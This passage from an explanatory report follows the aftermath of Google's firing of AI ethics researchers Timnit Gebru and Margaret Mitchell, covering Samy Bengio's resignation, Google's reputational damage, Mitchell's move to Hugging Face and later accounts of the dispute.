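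Gebru had co-founded Black in AI, and Mitchell had co-founded Widening NLP, which works on diversity in language-processing research. At least three of the four organisations that gave up Google's sponsorship had Gebru or Mitchell among their founders. Their anger was sincere, but it is a poor measure of opinion across the field. The president of the much larger International Conference on Machine Learning told CNN Business that it was still open to Google's sponsorship for 2021, although its organisers were discussing their future policy. Sponsorship packages at such conferences cost $10,000 or $20,000, so Google stood to lose far more in reputation and recruitment than in access to any one event.

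### Bengio's resignation

Samy Bengio had managed both Gebru and Mitchell, and had read Gebru the list of criticisms. In December he wrote on Facebook that he was stunned by Gebru's removal. Nobody had consulted him about it. On 6 April 2021 he told staff that he was resigning after about 14 years at Google and that his last day would be 28 April.

Bengio's farewell email did not mention Mitchell or Timnit Gebru. He wrote that he was leaving for "other exciting opportunities" and had learned how hard it was to organise a large research team in a way that promoted "rigor, diversity and inclusion". Reuters' *Google AI scientist Bengio resigns after colleagues' firings* cited people familiar with the matter who said the firings had influenced his decision. Bengio did not comment.

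Bengio had other reasons to leave. Croak's appointment in February had taken the Ethical AI team away from him, and *Google AI research manager quits after two ousted from group* (Grant, Eidelson and Bass, 2021) reported that it reduced his responsibilities. Croak told staff that Google wanted a manager who could concentrate on AI ethics, which had been a small part of Bengio's job. But the reorganisation resulted from the dispute, so it is hard to separate losing the team from objecting to the firings as motives.

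Apple announced on 3 May that it had hired Bengio. Dave and Nellis (2021) reported in *Apple hires ex-Google AI scientist who resigned after colleagues' firings* that he was expected to lead a new AI research unit under John Giannandrea, another former Google executive. ICLR's conference page *Samy Bengio* describes him as a senior director of machine learning research at Apple since 2021. The prospect of that job may have influenced his decision to leave as much as anything at Google did. Bengio's own words show that he protested about Gebru, but only the anonymous sources connect his departure to Mitchell's firing.

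### Google's assessment of the damage

At a staff meeting, an employee asked Dean about academics who said they would now read Google's papers "with more skepticism". Dean replied that the way to regain trust was to keep publishing cutting-edge work, including on responsible AI.

That could work only if outsiders believed that Google let its researchers publish unwelcome results. Nicholas Carlini, a Google researcher, had sent an internal email complaining that company lawyers had altered another paper on large language models. He wrote that the changes played down the problems the paper reported and removed references to Google's own technology, and compared them to "Big Brother stepping in". In April the founding editors of a new journal of AI ethics called on corporate researchers to disclose who had vetted their work and how. Savannah Thais, a Princeton researcher who contributed to the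 proposal, said Gebru's firing had brought the issue into the mainstream.

Simonite reported that Dean conceded in a May 2021 interview with CNET that Google had suffered a real "reputational hit" among people interested in AI ethics. The rest of the interview mostly promoted Google's annual developer conference, where the company announced a larger role for language models in its search engine and voice assistant. A copy of The Verge's coverage at The Verge Today attributes the damage to "the firings", in the plural. Dean's admission therefore seems to cover both cases, but he was not conceding that either decision had been wrong.

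Google also answered that it still had hundreds of people working on responsible AI and would expand those teams. Simonite wrote that the company portrayed Mitchell and Gebru's group as a tiny and relatively unimportant part of this effort. The group's dozen people were a small share of hundreds, but VentureBeat reported that the ten teams that moved under Croak had about 100 engineers, so Google was presumably also counting people elsewhere in the company.

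Headcount is also weak evidence of how freely those people could criticise Google. A Google source told Simonite that research on sensitive or commercial subjects would now need more input from lawyers, product teams and other specialists. These reviewers can catch errors, but involving them also gives the parts of the company with the most to lose more influence over what it publishes. One person who had worked on product changes with Mitchell and Gebru said they had learned most from the most critical voices.

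### Why Mitchell chose Hugging Face

Mitchell told Tech Brew in *AI-ethics pioneer Margaret Mitchell on her five-year plan* that after the firing she wanted to continue the same work elsewhere, and that big technology companies appealed to her at first. But she had no salary or severance pay, so she took consulting work, some of it for startups. This made her think more seriously about smaller companies and about jobs in the public sector and regulation.

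Mitchell chose Hugging Face, a New York company founded in 2016 that runs a platform where people share AI models, especially ones that process language. It also offers open-source software for building and running models. The company had raised $40 million from investors in March 2021. Bloomberg reported that more than 5,000 organisations, including Google, used the platform and that over 300 customers paid for its services. The company had about 50 employees.

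Reports differ on when Mitchell started at Hugging Face. Bloomberg, which interviewed her before she started, said she planned to begin in October 2021. Tech Brew, which spoke to her afterwards, said she had joined in August. Most likely she accepted the job in August and started work in October, since "joined" can mean either.

Her first task was to build tools for checking the datasets that developers use to train AI models. If the data leave out a group of people, such as women or older people, the resulting software typically works badly for them. Developers can report that failure in a model card once the model exists, but checking the data lets them find the gap earlier, when they may still be able to fix it.

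Hugging Face already recommended model cards to its users, and Mitchell told Bloomberg that she "wouldn't have to shoehorn in or retrofit" ethical processes. She told Tech Brew that she had become good at retrofitting in large companies, but that it was very challenging and the events at Google had shown how "intense" it could get. Clement Delangue, the chief executive, said he planned to make ethics part of every employee's job rather than have a separate ethics team that colleagues would consult once in a while.

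Delangue's plan addressed a weakness at Google, where Mitchell's team had relied on persuading product groups that did not answer to it. The plan has its own weakness, since a duty shared by everyone can easily be neglected. Hugging Face also had to add model cards to existing projects, because by Delangue's estimate only about a quarter of the 20,000 projects on its platform used them. Mitchell was also comparing several years at Google with a company she had only just joined, and she had not yet seen how it behaved when ethics and revenue conflicted.

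Tech Brew asked whether giving more people access to large language models might speed up the harm they do. Mitchell answered by distinguishing Hugging Face from BigScience, a collaboration of universities and other organisations that was trying to build a language model with more attention to ethics. She was in charge of data governance at BigScience, including questions such as how people can consent when developers collect their writing from the web. Her answer explained why she found the project worthwhile but largely left out Hugging Face's own business.

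Mitchell's longer-term aim was to give people a right to contest how models and datasets represent them. Someone whose text was in a training set could not object, and even if they could, developers would need a way to find the text and remove its influence from the model. At Google she had mostly worked on documenting systems and making them fairer, while this right would give people outside the company some power over those systems.

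### From building tools to public argument

Mitchell is now a researcher and Chief Ethics Scientist at Hugging Face, according to an undated profile by Harvard's Berkman Klein Center. PrometheusRoot's profile *Margaret Mitchell*, which lists an essay she published in March 2026, gives her the same job title.

In 2021 Mitchell worried that people might think she wanted to stop technology. She described herself as "very tech-positive", though she favoured slowing some technology down and regulating it. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, a 2025 paper she wrote with Sasha Luccioni and other colleagues, concerns software that carries out tasks on a person's behalf. It argues that the risks to people grow as they hand over more control, so developers should not build fully autonomous agents. The argument leaves room for agents that people can still supervise and stop.

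In *No, “AI” is not a Stochastic Parrot*, Mitchell (2026) returned to the paper behind the dispute with Google. Despite its title, the essay defends the phrase "stochastic parrot". Mitchell applies it to language models, which learn to predict the next piece of text and then generate likely continuations, but not to the larger "AI systems" that developers build around them. She argues that people associate fluent language with intelligence and so wrongly conclude that a fluent model must be intelligent, a mistake the phrase was meant to expose.

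*Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots*, a post on the forum LessWrong, disputes this history. It accepts that people are too quick to humanise AI and that the 2021 paper warned about this, but denies that the phrase itself was coined for that purpose. It also objects that a mistaken inference from fluency does not prove that language models cannot reason. That objection is sound, because a bad argument for a conclusion does not make the conclusion false.

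Mitchell was credited on the paper in 2021 only under a pseudonym. In the essay five years later, she defended it under her own name while working for a company that distributes language models.

### Later accounts of the firing

Mitchell told Tech Brew that she had spent her career getting through barriers, that Google had put up "another barrier", and that losing her income was like "having the rug pulled out from you". She did not discuss the files in the published interview. Her remark about severance makes an early financial settlement with Google less likely but doesn't rule out a later one.

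In slides for a 2022 talk, Emily Bender, who wrote the Stochastic Parrots paper with Gebru and Mitchell, said that after Gebru's firing Mitchell began "documenting what happened" and calling on people at Google to apologise and fix its systems (Bender, 2022). The next entry in Bender's short chronology is Mitchell's own firing. The sequence suggests retaliation, but it leaves out Google's allegation about the files, and Bender did not work at Google, so she could not have seen the decision being made.

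Gebru has written a book, *Deep Unlearning*, which she describes on her Mastodon profile as "a memoir & manifesto" and lists for preorder. She now runs the Distributed AI Research Institute, an independent organisation she founded after leaving Google. Democracy Now! introduced an August 2026 interview with her, *Deep Unlearning* (2026), by saying that Google had fired her for writing a paper about the costs and dangers of large language models. The introduction does not address why Google fired Mitchell.
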